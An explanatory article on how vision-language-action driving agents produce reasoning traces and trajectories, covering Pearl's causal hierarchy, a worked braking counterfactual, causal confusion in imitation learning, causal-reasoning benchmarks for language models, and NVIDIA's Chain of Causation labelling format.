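# Causal and counterfactual reasoning in language-model driving agents

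## What are language-model driving agents, and what is causal and counterfactual reasoning?

A driving agent is a system that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and outputs a plan for driving. In the past few years, researchers have begun to build driving agents around large language models, the technology behind chatbots, using versions that read images as well as text. They usually call such an agent a vision-language-action model (VLA). It outputs a trajectory, which is the car's planned path over the next few seconds, given as a series of positions. Many VLAs first write a few words about the scene and the decision. This text is the reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought.

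Researchers hope that the trace can contain causal reasoning. For example, "I slow because the pedestrian is crossing" gives a cause, and "If I kept my speed, I would hit her" compares the chosen action with an alternative. A language model can easily produce either sentence, but either can be wrong about the road or about how the software arrived at its plan. To judge them, we need to know something about how a VLA gets from images to a trajectory, and exactly what causal and counterfactual claims mean.

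### From camera images to a trajectory

Conventional self-driving systems are modular. One component detects objects, another predicts how they will move, a third plans a path, and engineers specify by hand what each component passes to the next. An engineer can therefore check the list of detected pedestrians to see whether the detector missed one. But *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), notes that hand-made rules adapt poorly to unusual situations and that an early detection error grows as it passes through later components.

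End-to-end systems replace the chain with one neural network that maps camera images directly to a trajectory or to steering and braking commands. The network learns by imitating recorded human drivers or by trial and error. It needs no hand-made interfaces, but without them engineers lose their inspection points. Hu and colleagues add that such networks remain fragile in situations rare in the training data and cannot take instructions in words. A VLA keeps the learned mapping and puts a language model in the middle. Its developers expect the model's general knowledge to help in rare situations and its text output to give people something to read.

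At each planning step, the agent receives recent camera frames, the car's own motion and usually a route instruction. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses three cameras facing forward and to the front left and right, with four frames from each at half-second intervals. It also uses the car's speed, acceleration and past actions, and an instruction such as "Turn Left". A vision encoder cuts each image into patches and converts these into tokens, the units a language model processes. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a VLA by the chip maker NVIDIA, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The car's motion over the past two seconds also becomes tokens in the same sequence.

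The language model continues this sequence one token at a time to produce the reasoning trace. In NVIDIA's example of a scene with roadworks, the trace begins "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". Some agents also produce a meta-action, which is a manoeuvre named in words, such as "decelerate" or "change lane left". A later component turns the meta-action into a trajectory. Hu and colleagues describe the Senna system, in which a language model makes the decision in words and a separate driving network turns it into a path. The survey calls this arrangement a dual system, with a slow model for deliberation and a fast one for driving.

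At the end of the step, the agent produces a trajectory. The Alpamayo-R1 decoder starts from random numbers and refines them in a few passes into 64 pairs of values, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair holds an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends. Equations of motion convert the pairs into positions, a controller steers the car along them, and the next step begins with new images.

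All this has to happen in about a tenth of a second. On a single high-end graphics processor, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds: roughly 3 to encode the images, 17 to process the inputs, 70 to write a trace of 40 tokens and 9 to produce the trajectory. A version without the trace takes 29 milliseconds. Writing the trace takes up most of the time, which is a practical reason to keep traces to a sentence or two. AutoVLA has a fast mode for simple situations that replaces the reasoning with a short fixed phrase.

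### How the text reaches the path planner

A trace that comes before the trajectory does not necessarily influence it. Whether it does depends first on how the developers have connected the two, which they have done in several ways.

AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then its trajectory as a single sequence of tokens. Zhou and colleagues grouped vehicle movements into 2,048 typical short motions, each a small change of position and heading, and added a token for each motion to the language model's vocabulary. Because the model computes each token from all the tokens before it, the reasoning is part of the input to every motion token.

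Alpamayo-R1 uses a separate decoder to generate the trajectory. The decoder reads the language model's key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results the model stores for every token to avoid recomputing them. The cache covers the images, the recent motion and the trace, and training determines how much weight each part gets. One reason for this design is speed, since the decoder takes 9 milliseconds to generate the trajectory, while the language model would take 222 milliseconds to write it out token by token.

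*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compresses the information much further. Its language model first answers a series of questions about the scene, earlier events and the right action, then produces one special planning token. The list of numbers representing this token can contain some information from everything the model has processed, including its own answers. The trajectory generator receives this list but none of the words.

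Some agents also generate text that never reaches the planner. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) edits the reasoning traces of VLAs to see how their trajectories change, but it excludes OmniDrive because that agent's planning component does not use the reasoning output. Other systems, such as VLM-AD in the survey by Hu and colleagues, use a language model only during training. The model writes explanations of driving behaviour, and a driving network learns from them alongside its normal training.

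These connections limit how a trace can affect the planned path. If the planner never receives the text, changing the wording cannot change the path. The text and the path may still agree, because both derive from the same images. For example, a pedestrian on the crossing can cause both the word "pedestrian" and the braking. If the planner does receive the text, it may influence the path, but the planner also receives the images and may have learned to rely on those instead. Researchers call a stated reason faithful when it reflects what actually produced the decision. The connections alone can rule out faithfulness in some designs, but experiments are needed to establish it in the others.

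### Scoring a trajectory

The simplest way to score a trajectory is to measure its distance from another one. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in metres between two trajectories at matching moments. With planned positions p₁ to pₙ and recorded positions q₁ to qₙ,

ADE = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|) / n.

A plan that stays one metre to the left of the recorded path has an average displacement error (ADE) of 1 m, whether or not a cyclist is in the way. Final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last pair of positions. Since there is often more than one sensible way to drive, testers may let an agent propose several trajectories and score only the one closest to the recorded path. With six proposals, the measure is called minADE₆. This measure is generous because the agent gets credit for a good plan even if it would have carried out one of the other five.

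ADE can also compare two plans by the same agent. Manalu and colleagues use it to measure how far a trajectory moves after they edit the trace or the images. A large value then means the edit had a large effect, but it doesn't show whether the new plan is better or worse.

Open-loop testing compares an agent's plans with a recorded drive. The recording follows what the human driver did, whatever the agent plans, so the agent never faces the results of its own mistakes. *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists further problems: the scenarios are often too simple, agents easily overfit to the recorded paths, and the car's own motion makes its future path too easy to predict. A car usually keeps moving much as before, so a network can score well by predicting that it will. The paper's comparison on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, illustrates this. Ego-MLP, a small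 network that receives the car's motion and no camera images, had an average error of 0.35 m over three seconds. UniAD, a full end-to-end system with cameras, had an error of 0.46 m with the motion data and 1.03 m without it.

In closed-loop testing, the agent drives in a simulator, and its actions affect what it faces next. NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim rebuilds real scenes in three dimensions from recorded drives. The agent plans, a simulated controller follows the plan, the simulator draws what the cameras would see from the new position, and the agent plans again. Testers count events such as leaving the road or coming too close to another road user. Fu and colleagues use the benchmark Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in an artificial world, covering 44 kinds of interactive situation. Its driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for violations. Fu and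 colleagues point to a notable gap between the open-loop and closed-loop results of earlier end-to-end systems.

Closed-loop tests also have limits. In the AlpaSim runs that *Alpamayo-R1* reports, other cars and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements no matter what the agent did. *Alpamayo-R1* also excluded events in which the agent's car had strayed more than four metres from the original path, to keep flaws in the redrawn images from distorting the results.

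An open-loop score measures how closely the agent's plan matches what happened, while a closed-loop run shows what happens when the agent carries out its plan, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. This distinction is causal, and there is a general theory for it.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (Pearl, 2018, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*).

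Association concerns which things tend to occur together. Its basic expression is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. For example, we can learn from sales records alone that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

To intervene is to set one thing in a situation to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets x. For example, a shop owner might ask what would happen if the shop doubled its price. Past sales at a high price do not answer this question, because the shop may have had special reasons for charging that price at the time.

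Counterfactuals concern how things would have gone had something been different. One of Pearl's examples is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" The expression P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have occurred had x been the case, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to a car that passes a green light. An associational question is what tends to be true when the car goes ahead. An interventional question is what would change if the light turned red. A counterfactual question is whether the car, which did go ahead, would still have done so if the light had been red.

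The levels form a hierarchy because information from a lower level does not, in general, answer questions at a higher one, while whoever can answer the counterfactual questions can also answer the others. For example, a controlled experiment can show that a drug works on average, but not how a particular patient who took it would have fared without it, since nobody can run that patient's illness again. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data leave the interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined. Collecting more observational data does not help, but an experiment or an assumption about how the situation works does.

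Such assumptions take the form of a structural causal model. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) defines this as a model with endogenous variables, whose values its equations determine, and exogenous variables, which represent the surroundings and are taken as given. Each endogenous variable Vⱼ has an equation Vⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Uⱼ), where PAⱼ stands for its direct causes within the model (its "parents") and Uⱼ for its exogenous influences. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

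### A braking example

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate b, which depends on the road surface: 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The road is dry with probability 0.9 and wet with probability 0.1, and nobody in the car knows which. At a speed v the car needs a stopping distance of

d = 0.5v + v² / (2b),

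and it hits the pedestrian if d is more than 20 m. Together with the probabilities for the surface, these equations make up a small structural causal model.

At 12 m/s (43 km/h), the car needs 6 + 9 = 15 m to stop on a dry road and 6 + 18 = 24 m on a wet one. It hits the pedestrian only if the road is wet. The risk under the intervention "drive at 12 m/s" is therefore 0.1.

Records of human driving could give a lower figure. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded drives in this situation, 900 on dry roads and 100 on wet ones. All the drivers on dry roads travel at 12 m/s. On the wet roads, 90 drivers notice the shine on the asphalt and slow to 10 m/s, while ten do not. The records then contain 910 drives at 12 m/s and ten collisions, a rate of 1.1%. This rate is correct as an association, but it is too low by a factor of nine as a forecast for a car that will hold 12 m/s on every road, because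 the road surface influenced both the speed the drivers chose and the distance they needed to stop.

Someone who has also recorded the surface can correct this. The collision rate at 12 m/s is 0 on dry roads and 1 on wet roads, and weighting these rates by how common each surface is gives 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 10%. Pearl gives the general formula as the sum of P(y | x, z)P(z) over all values of the third variable z, here the surface. It holds if z is the only thing that affects both x and y, which the data cannot confirm in a case like this. Without a record of the surface, the table of speeds and collisions is not enough to correct the 1.1% to 10%.

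Now suppose the car did drive at 12 m/s and did hit the pedestrian. Would it have hit her at 11 m/s? Pearl's method for such questions has three steps, which *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out under their usual names:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden facts from what happened. At 12 m/s the car would have stopped in time on a dry road, so the road was wet. Its probability rises from 0.1 to 1.
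2. Action: change one thing. The speed becomes 11 m/s, and the road stays wet.
3. Prediction: recompute. The car needs 5.5 + 15.1 = 20.6 m, and it would still have hit her.

At 10 m/s the same steps give 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m, and the car would have stopped in time. On the wet road, it could have done so from any speed up to about 10.8 m/s. The procedure gives the answer to an interventional question if the abduction step is omitted, and to an associational question if the action step is omitted.

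| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road | Stopping distance, wet road | Collision risk if the car drives at this speed now | Result at this speed, given a collision at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.3 m | 17.5 m | 0 | stops in time |
| 11 m/s | 13.1 m | 20.6 m | 0.1 | hits her |
| 12 m/s | 15.0 m | 24.0 m | 0.1 | hits her (the actual event) |
| 14 m/s | 19.3 m | 31.5 m | 0.1 | hits her |

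At 11 m/s, the probability of a collision is 0.1 before the event and 1 in the retrospective question. Both calculations use the same physics but different knowledge of the road.

A drive that ends safely also gives evidence about the road. If the car stops in time from 12 m/s, the road must have been dry, and on that road the car would also have stopped in time from 14 m/s, with less than a metre to spare. But 14 m/s is not necessarily safe next time, because the road may be wet and the risk is again 0.1.

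The example is simpler than real accidents in two ways. Here the collision establishes the state of the road, whereas evidence usually only shifts the probabilities of the hidden facts, so the counterfactual answer is also a probability. The answer also depends on which outcome is considered. If the car had been travelling at 11 m/s, it would still have hit the pedestrian, but at about 2.2 m/s instead of 5.7 m/s, and the slower impact probably matters more to her than the fact that the collision would still have happened.

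### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Papers on driving agents use "counterfactual" for two kinds of question, both of which appear in the braking example. "What happens if the car holds 12 m/s?" is a forward what-if question, which belongs to Pearl's level of intervention. It concerns an action the car could take now, given the current uncertainty about the state of the road. "Would the car have hit her at 10 m/s?", asked after a collision at 12 m/s, is a retrospective counterfactual, which is the strict sense of the word. Answering it requires using what happened as evidence about the state of the road on that occasion.

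*OmniDrive* uses the term "counterfactual reasoning" in the wider sense. Wang and colleagues train a model on questions such as what could happen if the driver decided to accelerate and turn left. In their example, the car would enter a lane for oncoming traffic and might collide with it. They produce these questions and answers by simulating alternative trajectories in a recorded scene and checking them for collisions, red lights and road edges. Chembu and colleagues class these alternatives as forward simulations of other actions. They point out that a counterfactual in Pearl's sense must include the car's observed behaviour as one of its premises.

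Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish counterfactuals from forward what-if claims. "If I kept my speed, I would hit her" sounds like a counterfactual, but it is a forward what-if claim in the trace of an agent that has yet to brake. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* describes interventional questions as typically prospective and counterfactual ones as retrospective. The more reliable sign of a counterfactual is that the answer uses the actual outcome to infer something about the hidden facts.

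An agent choosing a speed needs to answer the forward question, because it cannot learn from a collision that has not happened. In the example, slowing from 12 to 11 m/s does not change the probability of a collision, but slowing to 10 m/s reduces it to zero. An investigator or a court needs to answer the retrospective question. Pearl notes that civil courts ask whether an injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's action. For the speeding car, the answer depends on the alternative speed, because the pedestrian would have escaped if the car had been driving at 10 m/s but not at 11 m/s.

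Retrospective questions are hard to settle on a real road because the investigator has to infer the surface, the grip of the tyres and other conditions from the evidence left afterwards. A simulator records these conditions, so a tester can restore the same wet road with the same pedestrian, change the speed and run the scene again. The result is a retrospective counterfactual in the strict sense, at least for the simulated world.

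## Why might a safe driving agent need to reason about causes?

The case for building causal reasoning into driving agents has four premises, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. First, agents that imitate recorded drivers learn correlations, and these fail in new conditions. Second, causes keep operating the same way when conditions change, so an agent that relies on them should cope better. Third, language models supply causal knowledge that recorded drives lack. Fourth, an agent that states the cause of its decision gives people something to check.

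### Imitation and causal confusion

Many driving agents learn by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict what recorded human drivers did. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use two imaginary networks to show how this can go wrong. Network A sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Network B sees the same images with the dashboard covered. In the recordings the light is on whenever the car is braking, so A learns to brake when the light is on, and it predicts the recorded drivers very well. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so A does not brake for a pedestrian. B drives better despite having less information, because it cannot see the light and has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

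An agent that learns by imitation can rely on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it, an error researchers call causal confusion. For example, if a brake light is visible in recordings of human driving, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. But switching the light on by hand would not make a driver brake, so P(brake | do(light on)), Pearl's notation for the probability of braking after that intervention, is just the usual rate of braking. Testing the agent on more recordings does not expose the error, because the light and the braking occur together there too. The error appears when the agent's own actions determine what it sees next.

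De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks given the number predicted held-out expert moves better than networks without it, but scored worse when they played. The paper also reproduces another team's results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one without them, but had 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38. The spread was wide (plus or minus 5.72 on the higher figure), so the driving result is weaker evidence than the Atari results.

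A car's past actions are a common source of causal confusion, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were already doing. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have also called this the copycat problem and the inertia problem. Suppose a recording shows 30 seconds at a red light, with ten decisions per second. A network that always repeats the previous action is right 299 times out of 300, missing only the moment when the driver pulls away, but if it controlled a car, it would never pull away. Leaving past actions out of the input does not solve the problem, since a network can infer them from successive images. More data may not solve it either. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found the inertia problem in realistic simulated driving and warns that performance can even fall as recordings accumulate, because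 most of the new hours show the same few simple behaviours.

The success of Ego-MLP, the small network without cameras, comes from a similar shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built the network for *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and found that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. A rule that keeps the current speed and direction has an average error of 0.83 m, lower than the 1.03 m of the full UniAD system without motion data. Li and colleagues also gave blank images to VAD, another end-to-end system, which uses the car's motion as well as cameras. Its perception failed completely, but its planned trajectories hardly got worse. When they set the speed input to 100 m/s, the trajectories became absurd. Cameras do help in a way that the average error doesn't measure, since Ego-MLP's plans ran into the edge of the road in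 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD with motion data.

These experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used networks without language, but the problem has persisted. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, point to similar behaviour in driving agents built on language models. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026), an account of training a driving network, the research group KE:SAI still named the copycat problem as one of two key challenges. The group explains that a network that extrapolates its current speed brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The premise therefore still describes well what plain imitation tends to produce, though training may be able to counteract that tendency.

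### Why causes carry over to new conditions

In the braking example, the recorded collision rate at 12 m/s was 1.1%, although the risk of holding that speed was 10%, because most drivers slowed down on wet roads. If the same drivers moved to a region where half the roads are wet instead of a tenth, the recorded rate would rise to 9.1% (50 collisions in 550 drives at 12 m/s) and the risk to 50%. The formula for stopping distance would stay the same, so an agent that had learned it could compute the new risk from the new share of wet roads, while an agent that had learned only the 1.1% rate could not.

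Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent needs causal knowledge to perform well. Their agent makes a decision to achieve a good outcome, and they measure its regret, which is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy. They then change the environment through local interventions, each of which alters one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as wetting all the roads. They also allow random mixtures of these interventions. The agent receives a description of the change but no new training.

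Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is at most δ under all these changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the outcome. The error in each of the model's probabilities is at most γ(δ), which is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The reconstruction may miss some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to derive a policy with low regret.

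The proof uses the points at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose a child may run into the road, and a ball rolling out makes this more likely. The agent has to decide before it can see either of them. Braking costs 1 unit in delay, while continuing costs 10 units if the child runs out and nothing otherwise. The best policy is therefore to brake whenever the probability of the child running out is above 0.1. In a simulator, an experimenter rolls the ball out with probability q and otherwise keeps the child on the pavement, and the agent receives q as an input. If it continues when q is below 0.25 and brakes when q is above 0.25, the probability of the child running out must be 0.1 at the switch. The experimenter can then calculate

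P(child runs out | do(ball rolls out)) = 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4.

She has learned a causal quantity from braking decisions alone. A similar series of scenes without the ball would give a lower probability, and the difference would show that the ball affects the child. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, it may switch at a different q, making the estimate of 0.4 slightly off.

Real driving agents do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires an agent to do well under local interventions on every variable in the environment, which is far more than anyone has demonstrated for a car. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still imply some causal knowledge, but less complete. Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the outcome. Driving violates this assumption, since braking changes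 what the car behind does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the assumption. A shorter version of their work, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car that affects traffic flow and other drivers, but its proof requires optimal decisions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a related result for a fixed environment, which is that an agent that performs well on a rich enough range of multi-step goals must have learned approximately how that environment changes from one step to the next.

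None of these results requires the causal model to be in words. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone could derive one from the other. The agent in the example encodes the figure of 0.4 in its braking but need not be able to write a sentence about balls or children. The theorem also does not guarantee that training an agent to write causal sentences will make it robust.

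Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. Recorded drives are mostly observational data, so an agent that learns from them needs another source of causal information, such as experiments in a simulator or what people have already written about causes.

### Causal knowledge from text

A collection of recorded drives may contain no case of a ball rolling into the road, but a language model's training text probably contains many warnings that a child may follow one. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, explain how a model can acquire such knowledge without experiments. Their example is that temperature falls with altitude. A scientist can infer this from measurements on mountains, while a language model can learn it from an encyclopedia article. Observational data do not usually determine causes, but here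 the data include statements of causal facts, which the model learns only as words that often occur together.

Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models recite causal facts without understanding them, and that they will recite false statements in the same way. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly attributes the models' apparent skill at causal reasoning to knowledge recalled from training text. Recited knowledge could still make driving safer. For example, an agent might slow down for a ball because it learned from a road-safety leaflet that a child may follow. But the agent also has to combine such facts in scenes that no text describes, and researchers disagree about whether language models can do this.

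Scores on CLadder, a widely used test from 2023, seem to suggest that language models can reason about causes. Each question describes a small causal model in words, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes or no. GPT-4 answered 70% correctly that year. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) tested two open models that reason at length before answering, which scored 78% and 84%. By 2026, the best models regularly exceeded 90%.

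*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to distrust these scores. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% after training on superficial features of the questions. Many of the questions can be answered by just comparing the first two probabilities. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of what causes what, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the questions no longer had a definite answer. The models scored no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test of similar design.

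Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned the patterns of the program that generates CLadder questions. That would explain the high scores, but passing a test that a random forest can also pass is weak evidence for or against an ability to reason. CounterBench seems to have a similar flaw, since the random forest scored 79% on it. Still, a model that could reliably reason about causes should have done better than chance on CounterBench, even without using such patterns.

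Another way to separate reasoning from recall is to rename the variables. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions with X₁ and X₂. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average. Among the small models, the loss was 21.3 points in stories about vaccines, where everyday associations are strong. So the models had relied partly on familiar words. However, the main tests did not let the models reason before answering.

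*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to 48 students. Each problem had two independent causes of one effect. In a traffic version, a car ahead might brake for a red light or for a pedestrian. Seeing that the light is red makes a pedestrian less likely, because the light already explains the braking. People tend to make this inference too weakly, while most of the models made it strongly, and a simple causal model predicted their answers well. Step-by-step reasoning made many of the models more robust when random strings replaced the names or irrelevant text surrounded the problem. But most models also gave less weight than people do to causes that the problem had not mentioned. This could be dangerous on the road, where there may be a pedestrian as well as a red light.

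Results also depend heavily on the model and the task. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) poses open-ended what-if questions, and GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, at 64.62. *CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning in data analysis. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 81.0% on that test, and its successor GPT-6 reached 96.1%.

The strongest models of 2026 can solve many causal problems, so it has become hard to maintain that language models only recite. The claim that they only recite is more plausible for models that are small or have to answer at once, and this usually includes driving agents, which have time for only a short reasoning trace. A driving agent also has to find the possible causes in camera images, whereas all these tests supply them in words.

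### Reasons that people can check

If an agent brakes and writes "I slow because the pedestrian is crossing", a person can check the images for a pedestrian. This tests the trace's grounding, meaning whether what the trace describes is in the scene. The person can also judge whether a crossing pedestrian is a good reason to slow down. An engineer who reads thousands of such traces might find mistakes that the trajectories alone would not reveal, such as an agent stopping at the right place for the wrong reason.

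This works only if the trace is faithful to what produced the decision. Suppose the trace lists a pedestrian as the reason for braking, but the agent actually braked because the car ahead did. The pedestrian is there and is a good reason to brake, so the trace passes both checks. The next day a pedestrian crosses with no other car in front, and the agent doesn't brake. The engineer had approved a reason that had no influence on the braking, so she couldn't infer from it what the agent would do without the other car. She might have been more careful if the agent had given no reason.

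An agent can explain its driving fluently and still be confused about causes. A network that has learned to brake when a dashboard light comes on could also learn, from human explanations of the same drives, to attribute its braking to pedestrians. Oh and Lee ask whether reasoning in language cures such shortcuts or whether they just reappear in the reasoning text. They used accident videos to train several language models to reason about what would have prevented the accident before choosing an action. The models became more cautious, but hiding the object that had caused the accident changed their decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one.

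### Curing causal confusion without language

Some researchers accept that imitation leads to causal confusion but see no need to use language to correct it. De Haan and colleagues, for example, trained a network that can run with any combination of its inputs switched off, let it act with different combinations and looked for the one that gave the best results. Pong, with 30 features extracted from each image, has about a billion combinations, so they used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature helps or harms. The method found the true causes within tens of trials on two simple control tasks, but they had not yet tried it on realistic driving. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting situation to find inputs that the agent should ignore. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method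 never discards a true cause, and they illustrate it on two toy systems.

The copycat problem is easier to address because the misleading input is known in advance. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses this knowledge in a method that needs only recorded data. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) adds a separate memory module designed to extract useful information from the past without encouraging the network to copy its last action.

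KE:SAI changes the order of training so that its network first learns to interpret camera images and only then receives the car's speed. In the last stage, the network also receives up to three points on the route ahead, but the training program withholds each point 91% of the time, so about three quarters of the examples contain none. The network therefore has to learn to drive from the images before it can use the easier clues. The resulting driving network is small and has no language model, and it scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo models in AlpaSim.

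Training in a simulator addresses the cause of the confusion more directly, because the agent's own actions determine what it sees. A network that waits for the brake light would hit the simulated pedestrian, and the training would penalise it. Simulator training helps only with situations that the simulator reproduces correctly. If simulated pedestrians repeat recorded movements, for example, the agent cannot learn how people react to an approaching car.

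Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to robust agents however they were trained, so it doesn't favor language over these other methods. The argument for language has to rest on its other two advantages. It provides knowledge of situations missing from both the recordings and the simulator, and reasons that people can read. The first advantage may shrink as recordings and simulators improve. The second will not, because a network without language provides no reasons, so people have to run experiments to find out why it braked.

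## How are driving agents trained to state the causes of their decisions?

Driving agents need examples of reasons to learn to write them, but recorded drives contain none, so researchers have added explanations to the recordings. For BDD-X, a small collection from 2018, people wrote explanations of what the driver did. DriveLM, from 2024, breaks each explanation into steps that lead from perception through prediction to planning. *SteerVLA* (2026) notes that human labels tend to be more natural but take a lot of work. To reduce this work, DriveLM combines text generated by a vision-language model with human checks, and SteerVLA labels its data without people.

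*Alpamayo-R1* identifies three faults in existing labels. Some are too vague for an agent to learn what to do, since advice to "be cautious" fits almost any trajectory. Others cite things that did not lead to the decision, such as sunny weather or wide roads. In one example, the label says the car keeps its speed and goes straight because of construction cones and a digger ahead, which would be better reasons to slow down.

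Some labels also cite events from after the decision, because the labeler could see the whole clip. Suppose a car slows at a junction, and two seconds later a cyclist emerges from behind a van. The labeler may write that the car slowed for the cyclist, even though the driver could not yet see the cyclist. An agent trained on many such labels will learn to mention cyclists who are not in its images. NVIDIA's researchers call this causal confusion too, although the error is in the labels rather than in the cues an imitating agent relies on.

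### The Chain of Causation format

NVIDIA designed the Chain of Causation format to prevent these faults. Each label consists of a driving decision, its causal factors and a short text connecting them.

Annotators choose the decision from a closed list of seven entries for speed and eight for steering, with at most one from each group. The speed entries include following the vehicle ahead, yielding to someone with right of way, and stopping at a fixed point like a stop line. The steering entries include turning, changing lanes, and moving over within the lane to leave more room for an obstacle. Every entry corresponds to a recognisable kind of trajectory, so the list does not include "be cautious".

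The list of causal factors is open-ended, since nobody can foresee everything that might make a driver brake. Suggested categories include other road users, traffic lights, signs, road shape, lane markings, the planned route and conditions such as bad weather. Annotators record a factor only if it directly influenced the decision, and they mark their uncertainty when they have to predict what another road user will do.

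Each label is attached to a single moment, called the keyframe. NVIDIA uses rules to find 20-second clips that contain one of 16 kinds of situation. In 11 of these, the car reacts to something, and the keyframe is usually half a second before it starts to slow down or move sideways. If the car is stopping for a traffic light, the keyframe cannot be earlier than the moment the light turns yellow or red, because a green light would not explain the stop. In the other five, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes, the driver prepares over a longer period, and any moment in that period can be the keyframe. The label may include only evidence from the two seconds before the keyframe.

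### How people and language models write the labels

Human annotators work in two stages. They first list the causal factors in the two seconds before the keyframe. In the second stage, they also look at the six seconds after it, discard the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe, and choose the first decision after the keyframe. They then write the text, using only the factors from their list and, where relevant, the route and traffic rules.

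One of the labels in *Alpamayo-R1* comes from a junction with a stop sign on every approach. Under the labelling rules for such stops, the keyframe is half a second before the car begins to slow. The factors are the sign, the fact that it is an all-way stop, a black SUV on the left and a white car on the right. The following seconds show the decision to slow down and stop. The finished label describes the car as "decelerating and waiting at the stop sign, as it is an all-way stop", with the other two vehicles going straight and the car probably continuing after yielding to them.

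Even with a closed list, annotators have to use their judgement. This scene fits both "stop", because of the sign, and "yield", because of the other vehicles, but they can choose only one decision about speed. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors recheck 10% to 20% of them. Under the guidelines, they should reject circular reasons and prefer immediate causes to background conditions. For example, if a car stops behind another at a red light, the label should cite the car ahead. If no recorded factor explains the decision, the annotator marks the cause as "unobserved".

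The dataset has 700,000 labelled video segments, far too many for this procedure. NVIDIA's researchers consider it essential that people verify about a tenth of the data, and they automate the rest. A program first divides the car's movement into simple motions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and places a keyframe where one motion changes to another. A large vision-language model such as GPT-5 then receives the video at two frames per second, with the car's path and motions, and writes the decision, factors and text. The researchers prompt the model to take the factors from the two seconds before the keyframe and to use the next six to identify the decision. The ban on using later evidence for the factors therefore depends on how well the model follows instructions.

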